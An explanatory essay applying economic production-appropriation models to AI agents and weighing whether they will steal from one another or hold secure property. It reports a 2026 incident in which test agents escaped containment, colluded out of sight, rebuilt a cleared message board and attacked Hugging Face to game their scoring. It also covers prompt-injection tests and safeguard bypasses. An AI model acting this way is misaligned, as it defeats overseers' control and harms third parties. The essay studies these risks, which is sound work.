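# How AI agents would change economic models of production and appropriation

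## The model: producing, taking and defending without a state

Most economic theory describes people who get what they want by making it or trading for it. A smaller body of work also considers taking it from someone else, mainly using production-appropriation models. In these models, each party divides its resources between producing goods, taking what others have produced and defending its own, and no state enforces property rights. Economists have used them to study nomads and farmers, rival states and gold miners.

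The same models apply to AI agents, a newer kind of party. An AI agent is software, today usually running on a language model, that pursues a goal through many actions with little supervision. Its main input is compute, or processing capacity, but it can also use data, passwords and money. An agent could earn the money to rent a processor, or it could break into someone else's. If AI agents could take from one another as well as produce, which would they do?

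A model alone is not enough to answer that question, but it reduces the question to a few quantities, such as how much an advantage in force improves the odds of winning. Much of the disagreement about AI agents is about those quantities.

### Where the models come from

Economists recognized early that people support themselves by taking goods as well as by producing them. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, quote Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 divided self-interested action into war and contract, and Vilfredo Pareto, who in 1906 distinguished producing goods from appropriating goods that others had produced. Economists later built their theory on contract and production, and left war and appropriation to political scientists.

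Trygve Haavelmo was probably the first economist to model production and appropriation together, in 1954. He thought that nobody could understand economic development without considering appropriation. According to *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006), other economists did not share this view, and his work had no visible influence. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) describes how economists who study politics returned to the subject in the 1970s. Jack Hirshleifer then gave the models their present form in a series of papers from 1988 onward. In 1992, Stergios Skaperdas worked out when two parties without property rights would cooperate anyway, and in 1995, Herschel Grossman and Kim separated spending on attack from spending on defence.

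These authors call a world without enforcement anarchy, a term they use more narrowly than most people do. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) defines it as a system whose members are free to take resources and to guard them, with no higher authority setting the rules. Such a system can be quite orderly. The book version, *Anarchy and its breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 2009), gives examples that include states competing for the world's resources, Chicago gangs under Prohibition and male elephant seals fighting over females.

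### Two parties and no police

The simplest version has two contenders. A contender is a party that decides for itself and keeps what it wins, so it may be a person, a tribe, a state or a piece of software. Each contender starts with R units of resources, puts G of them into arms and turns the remaining R − G into an equal amount of output.

Arms here means any resources used to take or hold output by force. For software, that would include computing power used for attacks. The military vocabulary is a convenience. Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force* uses warfare as a metaphor for contention in general, including strikes, lawsuits and manoeuvres for promotion.

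Because no state protects anyone's output, everything the two sides produce, 2R − G1 − G2 in total, is open to contest. In these models, the two sides can't solve this by signing a contract not to arm. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that without a higher authority, a contract is worth something only if the parties can enforce it themselves by threatening force. If they gave up their arms, they would have no means of holding each other to the promise.

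What each side gets from the pile depends on a contest success function, the formula that turns each side's arms into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. The most common one is the ratio form:

p1 = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m)

Here p1 is the first party's chance of winning, and the second party's chance is 1 − p1. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, also called effectiveness or the mass effect, and it measures how strongly an advantage in arms raises the chance of winning. If both sides have equal arms, each has a 50% chance whatever the value of m. If one side has twice the arms of the other, its chance is 59% when m = 0.5, 67% when m = 1 and 89% when m = 3. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005) suggests that m was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

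p1 can be read as either the probability that the first party wins the whole pile or the fraction of the pile it gets with certainty. If both parties are indifferent to risk, the two readings have the same value to each of them, and the mathematics is identical.

### How much each side arms

Each party chooses G to make its own expected consumption as large as possible, taking the other's choice as given. The first party's consumption is

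V1 = p1 × (2R − G1 − G2)

Now consider one more unit of arms. It raises p1, and that increase applies to the whole pile. It also shrinks the pile by one unit, but the party would have enjoyed only its own fraction p1 of that unit. The rival bears the rest of the cost, which is why arming is so tempting. At the best choice, the gain and the loss are equal:

m × G1^(m−1) × G2^m / (G1^m + G2^m)^2 × (2R − G1 − G2) = p1

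The two parties are identical, so they choose the same amount, G. The fraction on the left then simplifies to m/(4G), the pile to 2(R − G), and p1 to one half. This leaves

m/(4G) × 2(R − G) = 1/2

or m(R − G) = G, and therefore

G = mR/(m + 1)

The arms share, the fraction of its resources a contender spends on arms, is m/(m + 1). Each side consumes what is left, R/(m + 1).

Suppose each side has 10 units, all of which it could consume if property were secure. If m = 1, each side puts 5 into arms and consumes 5. If m = 0.5, each puts 3.3 into arms and consumes 6.7. If m = 2, each puts 6.7 into arms and consumes 3.3. These numbers are only illustrative. In 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions, so even for human conflicts the value of m was an assumption.

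With m = 1 and each side holding 5 units of arms, neither can do better by changing its arms alone. A party that cuts its arms to 4 gets four-ninths of a pile of 11, or 4.89, and one that raises them to 6 gets six-elevenths of a pile of 9, or 4.91. Both are less than the 5 it gets by staying at 5. Mutual disarmament would give each side 10, but it is not stable. If the rival has no arms, a party that puts a tenth of a unit into arms takes the entire pile of 19.9. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, treats this as a serious flaw of the ratio form, since peace does sometimes occur.

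None of this requires a fight. In Skaperdas's sequence, the parties first choose their arms, then bargain over the output, and fight only if the bargaining fails. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the output, each side in the example with m = 1 could expect 4 units from a fight and 5 from an even split, so both prefer to split. Each side still loses the 5 units it has already put into arms. Most of the waste in these models comes from preparing to take and to resist, so counting only open fights would miss it.

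### Richer and more productive parties

Now suppose the two parties have unequal resources, one with 14 units and the other with 6, and m = 1. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that both still spend the same amount on arms, half of the average endowment, which is again 5. The rich side produces 9 and the poor side 1, and each gets half of the total. The poor side ends up with almost as much as it started with, while the rich side loses nearly two-thirds. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. A poor contender can add little to total output but can gain a lot by claiming a larger share of it, so it puts a greater fraction of its resources into arms.

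In *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, Caruso works through Hirshleifer's original version of the model, in which m = 1, and finds that payoffs are equal only while one side has less than three times the resources of the other. Past that point, the poorer side puts all its resources into arms. The richer side then gets a higher payoff, though its lead in payoff is smaller than its lead in resources.

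The more productive side can end up with the smaller share of output. Suppose again that each side has 10 units of resources, but the first makes four units of output from each unit of resources and the second makes one. The first side gives up four units of output for each unit of arms, so it arms less. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's solution, the ratio of the second side's arms to the first's is the productivity ratio raised to the power 1/(m + 1). With m = 1, that is the square root of 4, or 2. The first side arms with 4.2 units and the second with 8.3. Together they make 25 units of output, and the second side takes two-thirds of it.

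| | Consumption with secure property | Consumption under anarchy (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Productive side | 40 | 8.3 |
| Unproductive side | 10 | 16.7 |

Skaperdas sees a historical parallel in the repeated conquest of settled, productive regions by peoples from the Central Asian steppe. He also cites work by Gonzalez, who found conditions under which a country would turn down a better technology, even for free, because adopting it would weaken its position. But Skaperdas warns against taking the result literally, because it assumes that the two sides' outputs simply add up. If the outputs complement one another, or if the parties dislike risk, a side with more resources will generally have more power, and the more productive side need not be the weaker one.

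### When the gap in arms counts instead of the ratio

Under the ratio form, an unarmed party loses everything to a rival with a single bullet. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the difference between the two sides' arms decides the outcome. This is the logistic form:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(G2 − G1)))

The constant k has the same role as m in the ratio form. Equal arms still give one half. With k = 0.04, a party with no arms has a 27% chance or share against a rival with 25 units, and still about 2% against a rival with 100. Hirshleifer reasons that a victor has to find and extract the spoils, which takes resources even if nobody resists. He expects the ratio form to suit conditions close to an ideal battlefield, with full information and weapons that stay fully effective, and the logistic form to suit places with refuges, poor information and distracted winners. Which form suits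 a contest between software agents depends on how much the loser can keep out of the winner's reach.

The choice matters because peace can hold under the logistic form. Hirshleifer's example uses a fixed prize of 100 that nobody has to produce. With k = 0.04 and no arms on either side, the first unit of arms raises a party's share by one percentage point. That is worth 1 and costs 1, so neither side gains by arming, and each keeps 50. Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, explains that the prize is usually given from outside in rent-seeking models, whereas in production-appropriation models the contenders produce it, so a new contender adds output as well as fighting.

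One side may also give in. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 400 to one party and 100 to the other. The party that values it more spends about 66 units and takes 93% of the prize. The other spends nothing and keeps the remaining 7%, which is better for it than trying to match its opponent.

The logistic form can go into the production model by the same steps as before. When both sides have equal arms, one more unit raises a party's share by k/4. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

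k/4 × 2(R − G) = 1/2

and so G = R − 1/k. If R is smaller than 1/k, neither side arms at all. With R = 10 and k = 0.1, there is complete peace and each side consumes 10. With k = 0.2, each arms with 5 and consumes 5, just as in the ratio form with m = 1.

The two forms give different results when the contenders' resources grow. If R doubles to 20, arms and consumption both double to 10 each under the ratio form with m = 1. Under the logistic form with k = 0.2, arms rise from 5 to 15 and consumption stays at 5, so all the growth goes into arms. This result depends on holding k fixed as resources grow, which may not be realistic. Still, for parties whose resources could multiply quickly, it matters a lot which formula is closer to the truth.

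Skaperdas's 1992 paper covers a wider class of contests, and Caruso's survey lists its three possible outcomes. Neither side arms if arms are not very effective and the two sides are about equally productive. If they differ enough in productivity, only one side arms, the one with less to lose by not producing. Both arm when arms are effective enough. Arming by only one side counts as partial cooperation in this scheme, although that side dominates the other.

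### When anarchy lasts and when it breaks down

An arms share measures how much a contest wastes, but not whether the arrangement can last. Hirshleifer's 1995 article gives two conditions for it to last. Returns to fighting must diminish strongly, so decisiveness must be low enough, and incomes must stay above the minimum that the contenders need to survive.

A simplified version of Hirshleifer's model shows the reason for the condition on decisiveness. Suppose that whatever a side wins in one round becomes its resources in the next, and that both sides always put the same fraction into arms. If one side has r times the resources of the other in this round, it will have r^m times as much in the next, so a lead shrinks when m is below 1 and grows when m is above 1. When m = 0.5, a lead of 10% falls to about 5% after one round and 2% after two. When m = 2, the same lead grows to 21%, then to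 46%, and after five rounds the leader has 21 times as much as its rival. *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production* (Hausken, 2006) likewise places the abrupt breakdown in Hirshleifer's model at a value of m above 1.

Hausken gets a different result when the contenders are groups, because each member would like the others to do the fighting. Production and fighting can then continue side by side even at high decisiveness, although the balance becomes easier to upset as m rises. Hirshleifer's threshold therefore applies to contenders that each act as a single unit.

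Each side survives only if its consumption, R/(m + 1), covers its needs. A contender with 10 units that needs 6 to stay alive survives at m = 0.5, where it consumes 6.7, but not at m = 1, where it consumes 5. The highest decisiveness at which it survives is about 0.67. Higher decisiveness therefore threatens anarchy both by making small leads grow and by leaving each side less to consume.

Hirshleifer describes two possible outcomes of a breakdown. One is a more organised system, such as a hierarchy, in which one party dominates. The other is amorphy, his term for an absence of form, in which nobody holds anything long enough to defend it and everyone consumes what they find on the move. His example is fish in the open sea, which do not guard territories because their food does not stay in one place.

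*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009) models people trying to build property rights for themselves. Players can produce, arm themselves and contribute to a common system of protection. If they choose everything at once, they contribute nothing, because a contribution also makes other people's goods harder to steal and most of the benefit goes to others. A king who taxes everyone can end the conflict, but can then keep the surplus. The players do better if they commit their contributions before choosing their arms, provided that production is valuable enough for the number of players.

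The California gold rush shows how much the number of people matters. By the end of 1848, between 5,000 and 10,000 miners had arrived in a territory with no legal basis for property in gold. They set the size of claims at meetings, usually by majority vote, and helped one another keep claim jumpers off. Another 40,000 people came in 1849, and protecting a claim became harder. Boyce and Bruner attribute the collapse of the miners' system to free-riding, because with so many others around, each miner had less reason to help guard a neighbour's claim. But abundant land had also helped at the start, since newcomers could move further along the river, so the case does not show that free-riding was the only cause.

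### Where AI agents would change the model

All of these models were designed to describe people or groups of people. Writers on AI agents have proposed six ways in which software would differ, each of which changes a particular part of the model. These changes involve two further quantities. The attack advantage, θ, is how effective one unit of attack is relative to one unit of defence. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a party gives the next round relative to this one, taking into account the chance that there is a next round.

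| Proposed difference | What it would mean for an AI agent | Assumption in the two-party model | What would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | An owner can run many copies of one agent for the price of the compute | Two contenders with fixed resources | The cost of adding to G, the size of R and perhaps the number of contenders |
| Speed | A raid can end before anyone responds | Both sides choose their arms at the same moment | The order of moves, and the victim's chance of working out who attacked (attribution) and hitting back |
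| Weak defence | Digital property may be easier to steal than to guard | A unit of arms counts equally in attack and defence (θ = 1) | θ |
| Patience | An agent may care more about later rounds than a person would | There is only one round, so the future has no weight | δ |
| No casualties | Nobody dies, and an owner can restore a lost copy | Fighting destroys nothing | The losses from fighting, and the minimum income for survival |
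| Commitment | An agent may be able to bind itself by code | No agreement binds anyone | Whether both sides can fix G at zero in advance |

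## The case that AI agents will take from one another

Several of these differences suggest that an agent could gain more by stealing than by working. On this view, AI agents that no authority polices will use much of their compute to steal from one another and to guard against theft.

Most of the premises come from three works. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) covers the security side of the same problem. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems. All three discuss risks rather than arms and output, so their claims need some translation into the model's terms.

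### The argument in five steps

1. Attackers are cheap to copy.
2. Raids outrun defenders.
3. Digital property is poorly guarded.
4. Attackers risk no lives. A failed raid costs some compute and perhaps an account, and the owner can try again.
5. Therefore a unit of compute returns more when an agent spends it on taking than when it spends it on producing.

Hammond and colleagues assert the first premise, that developers can easily duplicate software and so spread the cost of training over millions of copies. Hendrycks contrasts this with people, who need nine months and then about 20 years of schooling and parenting to produce another working adult. Both describe AI systems in general, and an agent that produces goods is as easy to copy as one that steals them, so cheap copying doesn't by itself establish that arming would increase.

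The second premise comes from Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, who write that coordinated agents can attack infrastructure "at speeds and scales that outpace conventional human-led incident response". They also expect such agents to let small states and non-state groups carry out sophisticated attacks. But they compare the agents with human defenders, and an attack that is too fast for a person may not be too fast for another agent. They describe automated defenders too, such as Google DeepMind's CodeMender, a system of agents that finds and repairs flaws in software.

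Two arguments support the third premise. Hammond and colleagues call agents vulnerable extensions of the people they work for, because an attacker who manipulates an agent can get at its owner's private information or make it act against the owner's wishes. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that most agents today borrow the credentials of a person or an existing service. When such agents hand tasks to one another, a victim may be unable to tell which agent did what. Neither argument establishes whether attackers have the advantage overall. Hammond and colleagues say only that conflict could become easier and more widespread if the ability to attack grew faster than the ability to defend.

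The fourth premise is mostly implicit in these works. It seems to follow from the first, since an owner who can copy an agent can also replace it. But Hendrycks gives a reason to doubt it. He expects selection to favour AI systems that preserve themselves, because people will more often remove the ones that are easy to switch off. An agent that tries to preserve itself might be cautious about raiding others.

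Hammond and colleagues come closest to stating the conclusion when they write that there could be "huge advantages" to deploying agents that can exploit others, but they do not compare those advantages with what the same agents could earn by honest work. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list the monopolisation of resources among their threats, but they say they are anticipating threats that few people have yet seen in practice. The fifth step is therefore an inference from the other four, and nobody in this group has measured it.

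### Why thieves might come to outnumber workers

Hendrycks gives another argument for the same conclusion, which applies even if most owners never set out to steal. Natural selection can occur outside biology if three conditions, formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin, are met: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents could meet all three because they differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new agents out of old ones, and users adopt some agents more than others. Hendrycks's list of features that might help an agent spread includes the ability to copy itself onto other computers and the ability to acquire resources.

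Hendrycks's main example concerns the rules that owners give their agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has all the options of the first and a few more. It may rarely use the extra options, but it does better when a crime would be profitable and nobody would notice. Hendrycks concludes that agents with weaker constraints will generally outperform the others.

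A small advantage of this kind compounds. Suppose that agents spend their gains on running more copies, and that honest agents grow in number by 10% a round while agents willing to steal grow by 12%. The ratio of thieves to honest agents then rises by about 1.8% each round (1.12/1.10). If thieves start as 1% of the population, they make up half of it after about 255 rounds, or after about 53 if they grow by 20% a round. For people, 255 generations would take thousands of years, but Hendrycks expects generations of AI systems to be far shorter.

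By the same arithmetic, if better locks and lost customers cut the thieves' growth to 8%, their share of the population falls from half to 1% in about 250 rounds. So the result depends on whether theft slightly raises or lowers growth, and the selection argument assumes that it raises it. The calculation also holds the thieves' growth fixed, although they would have less to steal as honest agents became scarcer.

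People also do much of the selecting. Hammond and colleagues note that developers, customers and regulators help decide which agents spread. An owner may not want to copy an agent whose actions lead to lawsuits.

Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents played a repeated social dilemma, a game where each player gains by being selfish but all do better if they cooperate. Later generations could inherit the successful strategies of earlier ones. Populations of Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. Populations of OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those of Google's Gemini often stayed below 60%. These are old models, but the result suggests that selection does not make every population more selfish, and that the outcome depends a good deal on how the agents behave at the start.

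Hendrycks is mainly concerned with selfish AI agents exploiting humans. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the selection argument, likewise describes selfish traits as ones that expand the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans. Hendrycks does warn that arms races could leave AI systems "locked in perpetual conflict", but elsewhere he expects them to return one another's favours and to prefer their own kind over humans.

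The two expectations are compatible if AI systems form rival groups. Hendrycks's example is chimpanzees, which help members of their troop and attack other troops. The contenders in the model would then be groups of agents that take from one another. But if the main division is between AI systems and people, the selection argument implies that agents will take from people rather than from one another.

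### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large number of agents together attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and the agents broke out of the test's isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems (OpenAI, 2026). *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), an article on the news site Axios, called the attack a warning shot.

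OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task, but they thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

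The agents wanted a passing score. OpenAI had unintentionally given impossible tasks to many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it, whereas OpenAI's first statement described them as going after test solutions. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure to share.

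To see the full extent of the models' abilities, OpenAI had also used versions that refused fewer requests, without the filters that block dangerous activity in its products. It had disabled monitoring systems as well, according to Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI's ordinary products behave. The missing safeguards are less reassuring about theft in general, because an owner who wanted an agent to steal would remove them too. Anderson notes that a hacking group had already bypassed Claude's safeguards and used it for espionage, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

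The attack fits the third premise well, since the agents got into the systems of two technology companies. It also fits the fourth, since some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. The leader of a human gang might find it hard to get members to make that kind of sacrifice.

The evidence on speed is mixed. Hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours of learning of a way in. But the episode lasted days, and Hugging Face's security team and agents detected and stopped it. The attack had already slowed by then, partly because many test runs had ended and partly because the agents were finding little that helped them.

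The attack is weak evidence that agents will take from one another. The attackers sometimes got in each other's way, but they mostly shared tools, divided up the work and took risks for the group. They had the same developer and similar goals, so in the model they look more like one contender than 700. An experiment at Anthropic, in which agents with conflicting goals sabotaged one another, is closer to the case in question.

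### Theft as a living

An obvious objection to using the incident as evidence is that the agents were trying to pass a test, not supporting themselves by theft. OpenAI paid for their compute, and nothing they learned about the scoring could have paid for more of it. Many of them also had nothing to gain from honest work, because no legitimate solution existed. In the model, a party that can produce almost nothing loses little output by arming. The attack shows what some agents did when production was worthless, so it is weak evidence of what agents would do when they can earn a good return by working.

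A defender of the view can answer that an agent may steal whatever helps with its task, even if it doesn't want wealth. During the attack, the agents used four accounts on outside services, one of them for storing data, so they did take resources.

Anderson expects this to get worse because an agent with an ambitious goal needs more compute and access than it can get alone, which gives it more reason to recruit or coerce others. He also thinks that persistent groups will be the ones that survive attempts to remove them. OpenAI's technical report dates the agents' unexpected communication back to May, and Anderson notes that OpenAI once cleared their message board without detecting it, and the agents set it up again. But he admits that the evidence is mixed, because the group never moved on from its unambitious goal. He gives reasons to think theft by agents is more likely, but doesn't show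 that agents would gain from it.

To show that it pays, the view needs a comparison with honest work. Let w be what an agent earns by working with a given amount of compute. With the same compute, a raid succeeds with probability p and brings in goods worth V to the thief. If it fails, the thief suffers a further loss L, such as a closed account or a fine. Taking pays better when

pV − (1 − p)L > w

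Suppose w is 10, p is 0.2 and L is 5. Then V must be more than 70, or seven times what the agent could have earned honestly. If fast raids and weak locks raise p to 0.6, V need only be more than 20. If a failed raid also loses the agent nothing beyond the wasted compute, so that L is zero, the figure drops to about 17. These invented numbers illustrate how the second, third and fourth premises lower the V required. The premises don't establish how large V is, which depends on whether the thief can use or sell what it takes. The Hugging Face attack isn't evidence on that point because the agents were not after anything to sell.

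The advantage must also last after the victims respond. In the earlier example, two contenders have 10 units each and m = 1. If one holds 5 units of arms and the other only 2, the second gains 1.33 units of consumption per unit of arms by arming slightly more, and loses 0.29 through lower output. At 4 units of arms, the gain is 0.68 and the loss is 0.44. At 5, both are 0.5, so the second contender stops adding arms.

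So the fifth step describes parties that are still adjusting. Once they finish, one more unit of compute returns the same in arms as in production, and the important quantity is the share of compute that has gone into arms. The case would be stronger if it claimed that this share would be high among AI agents. Supporting that claim would require evidence that copying, speed and weak guards would push the share above one-half, its value in the basic model with m = 1, among agents that own things separately and could also earn a living by working.

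## The case that property among AI agents will be secure

Hendrycks's selection argument implies a population of thieves only if stealing helps an agent spread. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) also applied natural selection to software, but they expected it to produce honest traders, because they thought the builders of a computer system could make theft impossible inside it. Selection would then favour programs that make things other programs want to buy.

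They were writing long before language models, and they wanted to get useful software to evolve. But the programs they had in mind own resources, copy themselves when they succeed and serve owners with different goals, so the argument applies fairly directly to AI agents. It is the main support for the view that agents could hold property securely without a state and would spend little on arms.

### Which strategies last under which rules

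Miller and Drexler compare several ecosystems, by which they mean any set of evolving entities that interact under common rules. In each, they look for the evolutionarily stable strategy, which no other strategy can displace once most of the population follows it.

Their simplest case is a pair of tournaments run by Robert Axelrod, in which computer programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. On each move, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. TIT FOR TAT, a program that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both tournaments.

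The games averaged 200 moves. In a game of exactly that length, two players of TIT FOR TAT earn 600 points each, and two constant defectors earn 200 each. When the two kinds meet, the defector gets 204 and TIT FOR TAT gets 199. A lone TIT FOR TAT player among defectors therefore does slightly worse than they do. But once TIT FOR TAT makes up more than 1 in 397 of a large population, the points it earns against its own kind raise its average score above the defectors', and it spreads. Defectors can't spread among TIT FOR TAT players in the same way, because a lone defector earns 204 per game while the others earn 600 against each other. Defectors do well only against players that cooperate unconditionally, and they decline once they have driven those players out, so the stable strategy is to be "nice and retaliatory".

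Biology has different rules. Animals can get the energy and body mass they need by eating other animals. Predators evolve better teeth and prey evolve better armour, a term Miller and Drexler extend to a gazelle's legs and a skunk's scent. Plants waste resources in a similar way. Trees put energy into tall trunks to get light that would otherwise reach their neighbours, and those trunks would count as arms in the production-appropriation model. Plants that cooperated could stay close to the ground and store the energy as sugar or oil.

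The third ecosystem is an idealised market, where nobody can take anything by force. Programs can't live on gifts either, because those that give their goods away lose resources and die out, so a program that wants something has to offer something in return. Buyers still have to watch for fraud, so Miller and Drexler call the stable strategy "productive and wary". They admit that human markets grew up under the rules of biology, but they credit institutions such as courts and banks with moving markets away from those rules.

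### Preventing theft instead of punishing it

Human law mostly deters theft. Police catch some thieves and courts punish them, but a thief who expects to get away with it can still steal. Miller and Drexler wanted rules that no program could break.

Their first tool is encapsulation, which lets outsiders reach a program's data only through the operations the program offers. A program that keeps an account might offer one operation for paying money in and another for the account holder to pay money out. A stranger can't take money from the account if the program offers no operation for doing so. Their second tool is public-key cryptography. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature with it, so a program can't forge currency or pass itself off as another. They write that programs in such a system "could no more steal than human entities can travel faster than ...".

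Deterrence and prevention change different terms in the earlier condition for theft to be profitable, pV − (1 − p)L > w. Deterrence raises L, the loss from a failed raid, but a large enough prize still makes theft profitable. If the chance of success, p, is 0.2, honest work earns 10 and a failed raid loses 100, a raid is profitable when the prize is worth more than 450. Deterrence also requires someone to find the thief. Prevention reduces p to zero, which makes theft unprofitable however large the prize, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the thief.

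If appropriation is prevented in the two-party model, each party keeps what it makes, so the first party consumes R − G1. Each unit of arms a party builds reduces its output by one unit and gains it nothing, so both parties choose G = 0.

Low decisiveness would not have the same effect. In the earlier example, where one party has 14 units of resources and the other has 6, if m falls to 0.1, each party puts only 0.9 units into arms. But their output still goes into a common pile, and each gets 9.1. The richer party ends up with about a third less than the 14 units it would keep if property were secure.

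Security doesn't have to be perfect to have most of this effect. Suppose that a fraction s of each party's output is out of reach and the rest is open to contest. The first party's consumption is then

V1 = s(R − G1) + p1 × (1 − s)(2R − G1 − G2)

For two identical parties, the gain from one more unit of arms equals the loss when

m/(4G) × (1 − s) × 2(R − G) = s + (1 − s)/2

The right-hand side is the amount the party would have kept from the unit of output it gave up, which is all of the secure part and half of the rest. With m = 1, this gives G = R(1 − s)/2. A party with 10 units puts 5 into arms if nothing is secure, 2.5 if half is secure and 0.5 if nine-tenths is secure. This result is too optimistic if attackers can also spend resources finding new ways in, because s would then fall as G rose.

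### Permissions that programs can't forge

Encapsulation also needs a rule about which programs may send requests to which. Miller and Drexler's *Markets and Computation* (1988), a companion paper, adopts capability security. A capability is an unforgeable reference to something, such as a file or an account, together with the right to use it. Program A can get access to program B only if A created B, A's creator had access and passed it on when creating A, or another program that has access sends it to A.

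Most AI agents don't work like this. They usually act with broad standing permissions, so an attacker who hides an instruction in an email or a web page may not need to break in. As *AGENTCAP* (2026) points out, the agent already has the authority to do what the attacker wants. *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* compares this to giving a delivery service the keys to your house to collect a parcel. If you hand over only the parcel, the worst the service can do is lose or damage it.

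In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tested the idea on agents. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, with only about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers have machine-checked proofs that the code does what its specification requires and that a program can change only what its capabilities allow. Alhindi ran an agent on seL4 three times through each of 249 simulated banking and office-chat cases in which an attacker had planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could use every function, and 7% of the time when it held capabilities only for the functions its task needed. The restricted agent also completed fewer tasks when nobody was attacking it, 58% instead of 68%, but that difference could be due to chance.

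The model was GPT-4o mini, which is small and old, and a newer one might be tricked less often. But which calls the kernel blocks doesn't depend on the model. In a second test, a script took full control of the agent and made every call the attacker needed, and the kernel still stopped 73% of the attacks. Both figures are best cases, because Alhindi took each task's permissions from a known correct solution. Someone who has to grant permissions before knowing the task would probably grant more.

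The same design protects compute. seL4 also treats processor time as a capability, so an agent that floods a shared tool with requests uses up its own budget, and the other agents still get their turn.

### From programs to AI agents

Miller later extended the argument to people and AI systems in a book with Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann. In an updated version, *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann (2024) starts by observing that people tend to agree only to exchanges they expect to benefit from. Voluntary exchange therefore tends to make some parties better off without harming others, even when the parties want very different things.

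*Welcome New Players*, the Foresight Institute's chapter on AI, addresses the worry that advanced AI systems will seek resources whatever their final goals are. It considers this harmless as long as they can get resources only through voluntary cooperation. It adds that if one party grows almost as large as the rest of the world combined, it may no longer need anyone's consent. The chapter also warns that AI systems may deceive people, or cooperate with one another better than people can.

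Optimists also argue that patience and binding agreements could make property more secure. Cooperation succeeded in Axelrod's tournaments because the players expected to meet again, and an agent that cares more about later rounds has more to lose by starting a fight. The same chapter cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that agents able to read each other's source code might cooperate where people would not, so two agents might be able to make a binding agreement not to arm. Patience and agreements give agents reasons not to steal but leave theft possible, whereas encapsulation would also stop an impatient agent that had promised nothing.

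### Flaws in the software

A rule in software is only as reliable as the program that enforces it. According to Alhindi, the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their test environment through a flaw in the program that was its only connection to the outside. Ordinary operating systems also have a long record of such escapes.

Defenders can find flaws too, and Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* argues that AI tools for finding them are worth more to defenders than to attackers, because fixing a flaw denies it to every attacker permanently. This advantage helps only if defenders can fix flaws faster than new software introduces them.

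A stronger reply is to prove that a program has no flaws of a given kind. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes an autonomous helicopter whose verified software protected it from cyberattack during a 2017 flight in Arizona. Such proofs used to take experts a lot of work, but Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can now automate the hardest parts. It cites AI systems that have turned Fields Medal-winning proofs into machine-checked form. Galois sells this kind of verification, but AI's recent progress in mathematics makes the claim plausible.

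A proof covers only the properties in its specification. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* distinguishes two kinds of failure. A program may fail to meet its specification, or the specification may not fit the world. Proofs rule out only the first kind. They also apply only to particular versions of a program, and Alhindi's prototype used a version of seL4 that the proofs don't cover.

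### Persuading an agent to hand things over

Even if nobody can steal an agent's money directly, an attacker may still trick the agent into sending it. In Alhindi's test, every successful attack on the restricted agent used only functions that the task required. About half of these attacks used the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill, to send money to the attacker.

Miller and Drexler recognised this limit. They thought simple rules could eliminate theft but not fraud, because a rule against fraud would have to cover every promise one program could make to another. They relied instead on programs being wary of each other. A cheated buyer goes elsewhere and warns others, and programs could sell information about who had cheated in the past. Encapsulation helps because it prevents other programs from performing the equivalent of "brain surgery" on a sceptical program by altering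 its internals.

Reputation may work less well for agents that are easy to copy. Miller and Drexler's rules stop programs from using each other's trademarks but let any program create a new one, so an agent that ruined its reputation by cheating could return under a new name. Buyers could refuse to trust newcomers, but that would also shut out honest ones.

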